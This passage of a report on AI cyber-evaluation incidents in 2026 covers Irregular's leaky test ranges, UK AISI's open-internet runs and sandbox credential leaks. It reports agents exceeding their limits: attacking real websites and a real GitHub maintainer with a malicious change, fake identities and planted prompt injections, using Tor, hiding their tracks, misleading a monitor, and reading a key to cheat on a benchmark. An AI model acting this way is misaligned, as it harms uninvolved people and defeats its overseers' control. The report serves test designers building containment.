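Opus 4.7 had a different problem, which a truthful statement about the internet would probably not have solved. In 89% of its answers to follow-up questions it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission to attack. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part. A record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the site from 69% to about 23%, and most of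 the remaining activity was only reading. A message from the tester forbidding access stopped it completely.

The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. It mostly described the machines as part of the exercise and never asked whether it had permission to attack them. The phrase "the model thought it was a simulation" therefore fits only two of Anthropic's four incidents, those involving Mythos 5 and the research model.

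The research model looked best in July because it stopped by itself, but this may have been partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It was much more reliable when the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then did so every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. Given this result and Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit, a working way to end the task is one of the easiest safeguards a tester can add.

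Reminders about the limits of the task became less effective after a few turns. A reminder placed immediately before Mythos 5's next action stopped it in 90% of replays, but one placed three turns earlier stopped it in only 40%. The researchers added these reminders when an attack was already under way, so a rule given at the start might work better, but it would be risky to rely on one lasting through a thousand actions.

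None of this establishes what a model believes, because its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it and its answers vary with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also found signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, but it considers that evidence weak. It used other models to grade most of the results. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

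Even if it remains unclear what the agent believed, the replays show test designers which changes to the evidence or instructions alter what it does. A vague sign that a system is real had little effect, while an explicit statement about who owns the system or whether the agent may attack it had a large effect.

### Names and addresses that lead nowhere

Irregular could have avoided the accidental match by giving its fictional company a reserved domain name. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set aside four domain endings, including .test and .invalid, that no registrar can sell. A fictional company's website with one of these endings can't turn out to belong to a real company, now or later.

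Testers can give the machines in an exercise names ending in .test and use .invalid for links that should never work. The same standard reserves example.com, example.net and example.org for documentation, so they suit email addresses in made-up letters and manuals. Unlike names ending in .test or .invalid, these three lead to a live web page run by the body that manages reserved names. A request to one of them can still leave a badly isolated sandbox, but it won't reach a stranger's business.

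Numerical addresses need the same care, since made-up logs and configuration files contain many of them. Three blocks are reserved for documentation: 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, and 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. The newer IPv6 system has an equivalent block, whose addresses begin with 2001:db8. Network operators should not carry traffic to any of these addresses, so if an agent finds one in a planted file and tries to attack it, the attempt should fail.

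These blocks are meant for written examples. Working machines in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks, should have private addresses, such as those beginning with 10. The public internet doesn't carry traffic to private addresses either. But the tester's office or cloud network probably uses them too, so if the cyber range isn't properly separated from that network, the agent could reach the tester's own systems.

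A .test name reveals to the agent that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. Private DNS avoids this problem. DNS turns names into addresses, and a tester can run a separate DNS server for the range that contains only the names in the exercise. The server can map an ordinary-looking .com name for a fictional company to a machine inside the range. For any other name, it should reply that no such name exists.

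That last setting is easy to get wrong, because DNS servers commonly forward queries they can't answer to the public system. The fictional company's name would then work as intended, but a slight misspelling could lead to somebody's real website. One of Irregular's models ended up on a site with a similar name. Testers who want a plausible public name can buy the domain, but this protects only that exact name, and only while they keep renewing it.

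Package names have the same weakness. Anyone could have registered the missing package in the Mythos 5 test, because its name was unclaimed on the real PyPI. A private package server inside the range, with no connection to the public registry, would have let the model try its plan without publishing anything publicly.

The incidents also show how much safe names leave uncovered:

| Model | What led it to a real system | Would a reserved company name have helped? |
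|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unnamed model | The target's name matched a real domain | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target's name matched a real domain | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document named a package missing from PyPI | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Its target shut down, and it scanned nearby addresses | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It lost its target and could not quit | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta has not said | Probably, if Irregular is right that the cause was the same |

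Private DNS doesn't stop an agent that scans addresses, because the agent connects by IP address and doesn't need a name. Only blocking egress covers every row of the table. The block must also apply to the target machines, because the research model had no direct internet connection and reached the internet through its targets. A rule on the agent's container alone would not have blocked that route.

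The scenario's company name would have done no harm if egress had been properly blocked. Safe names are still worth using because they take almost no effort and still offer protection when a firewall rule is wrong. They also help if somebody later reuses the scenario in a test that deliberately has internet access.

### One evaluator, several labs

Labs hire outside evaluators partly for an independent check on their work, but when several labs hire the same evaluator, a single mistake can affect all of them. Irregular's mistake exposed one little-known website to models from several companies, and each company might have seen only the attacks by its own models.

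The labs depended on each other and on Irregular to learn of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts two days later. Anthropic found three incidents within a day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

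OpenAI and Meta therefore learned what their own models had done from Irregular, whose test environment had failed. Irregular seems to have told them quickly once it knew, but the discovery depended on Anthropic having the transcripts and deciding to check them. A lab can't make that check if it leaves both the test and its records to an evaluator, which is one reason the lab and the evaluator need to agree on log access and reporting duties beforehand.

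It isn't clear whether other customers were affected. Martin asked Irregular in August, but a spokesperson declined to give details because the investigation was continuing. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. The introduction to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), an interview with Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, names Google's models along with those of the other three companies. One line in a newspaper is weak evidence that a fourth lab was involved, especially since it doesn't say what Google's models did.

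The jobs site Simplify reports that Irregular also ran similar tests on two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, without comparable breaches. Nevo warned against concluding that these models were less likely to cause one. The caution is sensible because Irregular says such breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so even a few thousand runs without one would be very weak evidence of a lower rate.

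A shared evaluator also has advantages, because it can repair an environment once for all its customers and compare cases that no single lab would see together. Other evaluators may have avoided the problem. For example, METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A lab that uses more than one evaluator is less exposed to any one firm's mistakes, provided the firms don't share an environment.

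### What Irregular changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review of what models do during tests, and it has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to write down the setup of each test with its customers, which addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic. According to Simplify, the company has tightened its internet controls and added more verification before tests begin.

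Monitoring is harder for Irregular than for most companies because its logs are full of attacks that the models are supposed to make. Ordinary security tools flag nearly all of them. Irregular needs to detect attacks on the wrong targets, so its monitoring needs a list of the systems each test includes. If a test should be offline, a simpler alarm can flag any successful connection to a public address, since that is a fault whatever the agent is doing with it.

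Irregular also wants to check fictional names before every run, since people register new domains all the time. This is better than checking once, but the original check missed the site because it was obscure, and repeated checks could miss obscure sites too. Somebody could also register the name during a long test. Reserved names would remove the need to check, but Irregular doesn't mention them in its post.

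The post describes the incidents as one issue that originated in a single test scenario. That explains the matching company name but not the open internet connection, which Anthropic found in four scenarios, three of them without a matching name. Fixing only the scenario with the matching name would have left the more serious fault in place, so Irregular's tighter network controls matter more than its new approach to names. Irregular's spokesperson also said that the incidents involved no sophisticated cyber action, but Martin points out that this is hard to reconcile with the lengths Mythos 5 went to on PyPI.

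Irregular has promised a white paper on how to contain hacking tests and run them securely. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would contribute to the paper, and Irregular still described it as a plan in a post ten days later. Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

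## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with open internet access

AISI connected its hacking tests to the internet on purpose, whereas Irregular's tests were online by mistake. In July 2026, some of AISI's agents used the connection to target real people and organisations.

UK AISI used the tests to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges. In each run, an agent had to work through many steps on its own to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, which AISI can arrange because the developers trust it as a tester.

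AISI gives two reasons for the open connection. A capable human attacker has the internet, so a model without it might look weaker than it is, and the agents also needed to download tools. Only the first reason calls for fully open access, because agents can get tools from a short allowlist or from copies the tester saved beforehand. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests that encouraged agents to hack had the loosest controls.

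Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. No agent reached those systems, but this is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure because none tried to break out. The agents had little reason to try, since they already had open internet access.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, spread over ten runs:

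| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. The five other models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's rate would complete nine runs without an incident about one time in eight, so these results are weak evidence that any one of the five goes out of scope less often than Mythos 5.

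Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, for projects that fitted the theme of its challenge, and picked one unconnected to AISI. It then submitted a malicious code change to the project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

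The agent also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, trying to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It planted prompt injections where it expected strangers' AI assistants to read them.

Payloads from the tests were also on a publicly reachable server, so anyone who found the files was at risk, not only the people the agent had chosen. One member of the public opened some of the malicious code, but had suspected what it was and used an isolated environment.

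One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, including an access token it had exposed publicly. Separate virtual machines did not isolate the runs from each other, just as separate containers had not in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI could wipe its own package server, but AISI had to ask GitHub to remove what the agents had left.

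The token is also hard for a tester to manage. A tester can list the keys issued before a run and revoke them afterwards, but an agent with open internet access can obtain new ones that aren't on the list. Ending the run doesn't cancel these, so the tester has to search the transcript for every account the agent opened and every token it received, and shut each one down at the service that issued it.

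AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. A less attentive maintainer might have approved the change.

### How AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using it to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

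AISI's staff resolved the issue by checking what the agent was attacking. This was a much better response than OpenAI's on 27 June, when staff let the compromised run continue.

But the activity had begun on 25 July, about three days earlier, and the fake accounts and messages to strangers had not set off an alarm. AISI had allowed visits to GitHub, and an agent's visits look much like a programmer's to a general network monitor. AISI had not built a monitor for these tests that tracked the agent's actions and compared them with what the test included, which it would have needed to spot the problem sooner.

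AISI had some reason to expect trouble. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two days later it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, so it had staff who understood this kind of monitoring well. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

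AISI correctly stresses that its setup doesn't reflect how the public gets these models. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Some customers therefore run the model with less protection than AISI's statement suggests. The article also reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

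### Which causes mattered most

All 19 actions depended on open access, because an agent without internet access can't contact a stranger. Open access doesn't explain the misuse, though, since agents in the other 112 runs had it too and stayed within the exercise.

AISI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents had no explicit list of what they must not do online, as quoted by Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI thought that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them respect people's intentions, might not need one.

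The agents apparently had a list of out-of-scope targets. In AISI's later experiments, Mythos 5 once treated the maintainer's absence from such a list as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. This is bad reasoning, but it points to a weakness in the design, because a list of exclusions can't name everyone on the internet. A list of permitted targets can be short and complete.

AISI also made mistakes in the tasks, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. Agents seem more likely to take forbidden routes when a task is hard or broken, as probably happened in OpenAI's tests. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so a correct prompt would not have reliably prevented the behaviour.

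The absence of a monitor gave the agents three days to write to people, but it did not cause them to do so.

Open internet access was the most important of these causes for a tester, because removing it would have prevented all 19 actions whatever the models were inclined to do. The other causes affect how often an agent attempts such actions and how far it gets.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger

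Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so AISI researchers tested whether it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 October, found that the model often kept attacking in situations where, if asked, it would correctly say that the attack would harm a real person.

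A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long runs the harness periodically replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, a process called compaction. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator making up the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

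With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, where continuing means either preparing or attempting an attack. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

The drop from 25 to 3 is the most useful result for testers. More information about the maintainer did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, but a direct prohibition stopped it nearly nine times in ten. A clear rule in the original prompt, where testers normally put such rules, might have worked even better. Such a rule would probably have been worth having in July, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a rule to replace a network block.

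Compaction may have made the problem worse. The original summary described real people and parts of the real internet with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model carried its mistake forward each time it resumed work. The researchers replaced those words before their experiments and the attacks continued, which suggests that the wording was not the main cause. Testers can still address the wording easily by making the harness copy the list of permitted targets and the rules word for word into every summary.

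Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Another was the circular argument that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved person, so the person under attack could not be one. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, because honest mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions allowed them to finish the task, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm it.

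Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

But three of those four, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, often continued the attack on the maintainer when the researchers placed them partway through the original run. The two results aren't directly comparable, because only the second counts preparation, but they suggest that a model may continue an attack it would rarely start. Monitoring should therefore intervene at the first out-of-scope action.

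The low rates are also less reassuring than they look. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and they may behave differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for not completing an attack. Ordinary barriers, rather than its own judgement, often stopped Mythos 5. In one simulated run, it gave up on an approach after meeting a blocked email port and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

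AISI investigated its own incident and shared findings with Anthropic throughout. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. METR should provide a more independent check. AISI said in August that it wanted METR to review the incident, and in October it was sharing the transcripts with METR and arranging access for it, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

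### The changes of 1 October

According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI does not expect better-behaved models to solve the problem.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and spent the next two months rebuilding their controls with support from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes the first phase of that work, after which most testing could resume.

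In August AISI planned finer controls on internet access, but by October it had removed internet access from its agentic cyber tests. It blocks outbound traffic both in the sandbox and through cloud network rules at the host machine level. Agents use local copies of the resources they need. Checks before each run confirm that the isolation and monitoring work, and a live monitor follows the run and can stop a step.

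Each of these controls covers some of the ways in which the others can fail:

| Control | What it catches | How it could fail | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the sandbox | An agent's direct attempts to go online | A tester supplies the wrong settings, or the agent takes control of the sandbox | The cloud rules |
| Cloud rules for the host | Traffic from a sandbox with a missing or broken block, or from an agent that has escaped to the host | A tester writes a rule too loosely, or an agent steals credentials that let it change the rules | The sandbox block, if the agent is still inside, and the monitor |
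| Local copies | Requests for tools that would otherwise need a connection | A copy is missing, and a tester opens a connection to fetch it | The pre-flight checks, if they test for open connections |
| Live monitor | Out-of-scope actions that the network permits | The monitor misses a step or accepts the agent's excuse | Both network blocks |
| Pre-flight checks | A block or monitor that isn't working at the start | The fault appears after the run begins | The live monitor and whichever block still works |

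The two network blocks are useful together only if they don't share a weakness. An agent that gains full control of the sandbox can interfere with a block set inside it, so the second block has to be out of the agent's reach. Cloud rules are out of reach as long as no credential that can edit them is available in the sandbox or on the host. If one automated script writes both sets of rules, a single error could open both blocks.

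Local copies improve security by removing the need for exceptions. When a test needs one package from the internet, somebody usually makes an exception for it, and these exceptions accumulate. Local copies also avoid the indirect route that OpenAI's agents found through a package server, provided the machine holding the copies has no internet connection of its own. However, somebody has to work out beforehand what the agents will need, and an agent may fail a task because a harmless tool is missing.

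The monitor is the only one of these controls that can distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one on the same network. Suppose a range contains the target and a machine that runs the exercise. The network may have to let the agent reach both, but the monitor can stop a command aimed at the machine running the exercise. Stopping a step before it runs matters because a later alert would not have recalled the messages that Mythos 5 sent.

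A monitor has to make that judgement well, however, and Mythos 5's reasoning apparently misled Anthropic's monitor in the PyPI case. A monitor for a cyber range should therefore check each command against the list of permitted targets, and should not let a command through just because the agent says the target is simulated.

Pre-flight checks only confirm that a test is set up as intended. They would have prevented Irregular's accidental connection but not AISI's incident, because AISI's network was set up as the testers intended. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving any agent internet access. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly described and solvable by the intended route, which OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face breach does not include.

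### What closing the internet costs

AISI had a serious argument for open access, which was that a government that wants to know how dangerous a model would be in criminal hands needs a test that resembles what criminals can do. Criminals can search for newly published flaws, read documentation and download tools during an attack. If a model fails offline only because it couldn't look something up, the result understates the danger. A falsely low score could lead a developer or a government to release a model with too few safeguards, which would put many more outsiders at risk.

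However, an open test exposes people to risk without asking them. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies. AISI did not intend the attacks, but it had knowingly accepted some risk on behalf of strangers, and the maintainer had no say in it.

Open internet access can also distort the measurement it is meant to improve. After one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for others, later runs were no longer independent trials. If a later agent had used them to solve the challenge, its score would have been hard to interpret. The count of nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43 is also hard to interpret, because some of those runs may have influenced others.

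Local copies of the standard hacking tools, software documentation and a database of known flaws restore much of the lost realism, and are probably most of what an agent needs to attack a simulated network. They can't provide live services that respond to the agent, or resources it thinks to look for only during the run. An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by checking transcripts from earlier runs with open internet access and counting the successes that depended on something no local copy would have held. The evaluator should also report that the test was offline, so that nobody mistakes the score for the most the model could do.

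Testers can also use a simulated internet, as AISI did for its 100 challenges. This exposes nobody to the agent's actions, but a capable model may detect the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its behaviour in those runs hard to interpret.

Testing some abilities, such as talking a maintainer into accepting bad code, seems to require a real person, but it doesn't require the open internet. An evaluator could set up a private copy of a code-sharing site and pay programmers to act as the maintainers, after telling them what they might face. This is slower and more expensive than using an open connection, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford it, but everyone the agent tried to deceive would have agreed to take part.

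## Real keys inside the test environment: the Red Hat and a16z experiments

Cutting off the internet, as AISI did in October, makes it hard for an agent to send a stolen key anywhere, but the agent can still read the key or use it through a service that the test has to leave open. Two experiments from the spring of 2026 illustrate these problems. In one, a tester measured how often a willing agent could collect the secrets around it. In the other, engineers had blocked every outside connection, but their agent still found a real key and benefited from it.

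### Red Hat's test with a model that never refuses

Roy Belio of the software company Red Hat wanted to know which parts of a server setup would withstand attacks if the model itself did not resist them. Belio's *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, published on 26 May 2026, describes attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that AISI also studied. OpenClaw ran on OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for managing containers.

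Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so a test with either would have measured the model's training, not the platform. Belio instead used an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that anyone can download. This version complied with every prompt. Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse, though it may also weaken its reasoning. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two differ, and removes that direction from the model's weights.

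Belio wrote 15 probes, each covering one kind of attack, for garak, an open-source security scanner for language models. The probes produced 91 prompts at each of three levels of protection, or 273 in all. Each attempt used a single prompt, but the agent could read any error its commands caused and try another approach on its own.

The lowest level, tier 0, had no protection. The agent's tools ran in the gateway, which also held 22 sensitive environment variables, including API keys, a login token and credentials for the cluster. At tier 1, the gateway sent each command over SSH, a standard protocol for remote logins, to a separate container that held none of these secrets. A network rule also limited what that container could reach. Tier 2 added a classifier that screened prompts for injection.

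| Attack | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading environment variables | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Stealing the container's access token | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading stored secrets | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaining control of the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions in encoded text | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
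| Planting instructions in the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Moving the tools away from the credentials accounts for the improvement against the three kinds of probe that looked for secrets. Belio added the network rule in the same step, so the percentages alone can't separate the effects of the two controls, but a network rule wouldn't stop a command from printing a variable on the machine where it runs. The rule did stop attacks on the cluster, by blocking connections to the server that controls it.

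The samples are small, at about six prompts per probe. One memory probe's success rate rose from 17% at tier 1 to 33% at tier 2. Chance probably explains much of that change, since adding a classifier is unlikely to have made the attack easier. The zeros for secrets are more reliable than six prompts would normally allow, because the secrets were no longer there to read.

Belio found that the network rule still let the sandbox send DNS lookups to any server on the internet, and that data hidden in those lookups got out. A first attempt to restrict the lookups failed because the platform translates the DNS service's address before it applies the rule. A rule that identified the cluster's DNS servers by their labels worked, but data could still leave if those servers forward lookups for unknown names to public DNS. If the keys had been in the sandbox, blocking ordinary connections would not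 have prevented them from leaking.

The classifier wouldn't have protected them either. It caught encoded instructions but allowed a plain request to read a system file and send it to an outside server.

This separation is necessary even when a model refuses obvious attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The credentials were in the employee's home directory, and Claude had no obvious reason to distrust a request from its own user.

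Belio's altered model was willing but probably not very skilled, so the experiment is better evidence about careless exposure of keys than about an agent that can find new flaws in the gateway. The gateway still held the 22 variables at every tier, so a tool that runs there, like the mail tool in the email test, could expose them.

### The a16z agent and the key in a server's settings

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Daejun Park and Matt Gleason, security engineers at the investment firm a16z crypto, describe testing whether an ordinary coding agent could turn software flaws into working attacks. They chose 20 past attacks on financial services that run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and had the agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, try to reproduce each one on a copy of Ethereum as it stood before the attack. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Bypasses Sandbox Controls in a16z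 DeFi Study* dates their write-up to 28 April 2026.

The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases on the first run, but it cheated by working from the real attacks. The testers had given it access to Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum records, so that it could read its targets' source code. The agent also used the site to look up later transactions, where it found the attacks.

Park and Gleason then built an isolated environment. They restricted Etherscan to contracts' source code and descriptions of how to call them, and blocked all external network access. The agent got its Ethereum data from a local server, called a node, which they had fixed at a point before the attack. The success rate fell to 2 in 20.

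The local node used the testers' API key to get data from Alchemy, a company that provides access to Ethereum. In one case the target's source code wasn't available and the agent was struggling. It requested the local node's settings, which included the Alchemy address with the key in plain text. The agent tried to connect to Alchemy directly, but the firewall blocked it. It then switched the node to a later point in Ethereum's history, read the record of the real attack there, switched the node back and wrote a successful attack of its own.

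Park and Gleason call this a sandbox escape, though the agent never opened an outside connection itself. The firewall stopped it from using the stolen key, but the agent didn't need the key because the node would fetch the same data for it. The node was in effect an unplanned credential broker, and it accepted requests that a planned one should have rejected. OpenAI's package server, with its shared credential, had a similar weakness.

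Park and Gleason put a proxy in front of the node to allow standard blockchain queries and block debugging commands. This addresses both faults, because the request for the settings and the instruction to move the node were both debugging commands. If they had only hidden the key, the agent could still have moved the node.

They don't mention replacing the key. Replacing it would have been sensible, because the node's reply had gone to the model's provider and probably into the transcript as well. A key that an agent has read is no longer secret, even if the firewall blocked the agent's attempt to use it.

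### How real keys get into a sandbox

Alchemy's key was in the sandbox because a server there needed it. Many other keys end up there without anyone deciding to provide them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that coding agents usually inherit whatever credentials are already in the developer's environment.

| Route | How the key gets in | How to close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited environment variables | A program started from the tester's shell receives the shell's variables | Start with an empty environment and add only the variables the run needs |
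| Mounted home directories | The tester shares a folder that also holds cloud, Git or SSH logins | Share a separate project folder, never the home directory |
| Cloud metadata services | A cloud machine can request a token for its own account from an internal address | Block that address and give the machine's account no useful rights |
| Copied configuration | A settings file that comes with the project contains a key | Copy only the files the task needs and scan them for keys |
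| Old snapshots | Somebody logged in before saving the machine's state | Build from a clean recipe and revoke every key the snapshot ever held |
| Browser profiles | A copied profile contains cookies and saved passwords | Create a new profile and log in only to test accounts |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks still tell developers to put keys in environment variables. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that removes variables that look like credentials before the agent starts. Starting with an empty environment is safer because a filter may miss a key with an unusual name. Startup files can also put the variables back. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of healthcare agents that found keys in shell startup files, project settings files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read.

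Making a shared folder read-only doesn't protect the secrets in it, because an agent can still read them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to remove before sharing code with an agent, including cloud logins, package registry tokens, private keys, and Docker and Git settings.

Settings for agent tools need the same check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and its configuration files often include a key for each tool. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey that found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. A tester who copies one of these files to reproduce a customer's agent may also copy a working key.

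Cloud metadata services are easy to overlook because they don't involve a file. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tried to reach Amazon's and Google's metadata services from inside a commercial sandbox, and both requests timed out. They caution that this shows only that the services were unreachable during that run. Testers can repeat the same requests before they start a test.

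Snapshots and browser profiles can restore access the tester has forgotten about. Deleting a key from a running machine doesn't remove it from earlier snapshots, and a container image may keep a deleted file in an older layer. A browser cookie can be worse than a saved password because it may let the agent skip the second login step that would stop someone who had only the password.

### A small leak rate over 500 runs

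*The following example is an illustration with invented figures, not a measurement.* Suppose each run has a 0.2% chance of leaking the key it uses, and the runs are independent. The chance that a single run does not leak is 0.998, so the chance that none of 500 runs leaks is 0.998^500, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 63%.

So a fault that a tester would probably not see in ten trial runs is more likely than not to occur in the full batch. Cutting the leak rate to 0.02% would reduce the chance of a leak in the batch to about 10%, which is still high if the key matters.

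Giving each run its own key doesn't change the 63%, but it greatly reduces the damage. Suppose also that a run needs up to $10 of model use, and that the tester would otherwise use one shared key for 90 days:

| | One shared 90-day key | 500 separate one-hour keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak | 63% | 63% |
| Access from one leaked key | Everything that any of the runs needs | What one run needs |
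| How long a leaked key works | Up to 90 days | Up to one hour |
| Spending cap on a leaked key | $5,000, to cover the whole batch | $10 |
| Finding the source of the leak | The tester must search 500 runs | The key identifies the run |
| Effect of revoking the key | Every remaining run stops | One run stops |

The batch averages one leak, so the expected exposure with separate keys is about one hour of access to one run's resources. The chance of three or more leaks is about 8%, but even three of these keys are far less useful to a thief than the shared one.

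The assumption that runs are independent is optimistic, because if the tester mounts the wrong folder in every run, all 500 may leak. Separate keys still limit each leak, unless the folder contains the main credential that issues them. A thief with that credential can make as many new keys as they like, so it has to be stored where no sandbox can reach it.

An hour is also a long time for an automated attacker. Short key lifetimes help most when someone finds a key later in a log or a public message. If an attacker controls the agent during the run, limits on what the key can do matter more.

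### Setting up credentials for a run

The safest choice is a fake service that needs no real credential, such as a fake mail server. If the test needs a real service, the tester should create a dedicated test account that holds only invented data and has no access to production systems. In *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, AWS calls for dedicated test credentials and warns that shared or long-lived ones may end up in logs and reports. A token with limited permissions for a staff member's ordinary account is a poor substitute, because one mistake in those permissions could expose that person's real work.

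Just before each run, a program outside the sandbox should request a new token for that account. The token should permit only the actions the task needs, expire soon after the run is due to end, and carry a label that identifies the run. Hartman (2026) notes in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* that the large cloud providers and GitHub can already issue such tokens. Hartman's design makes them non-renewable, so an agent can't extend one.

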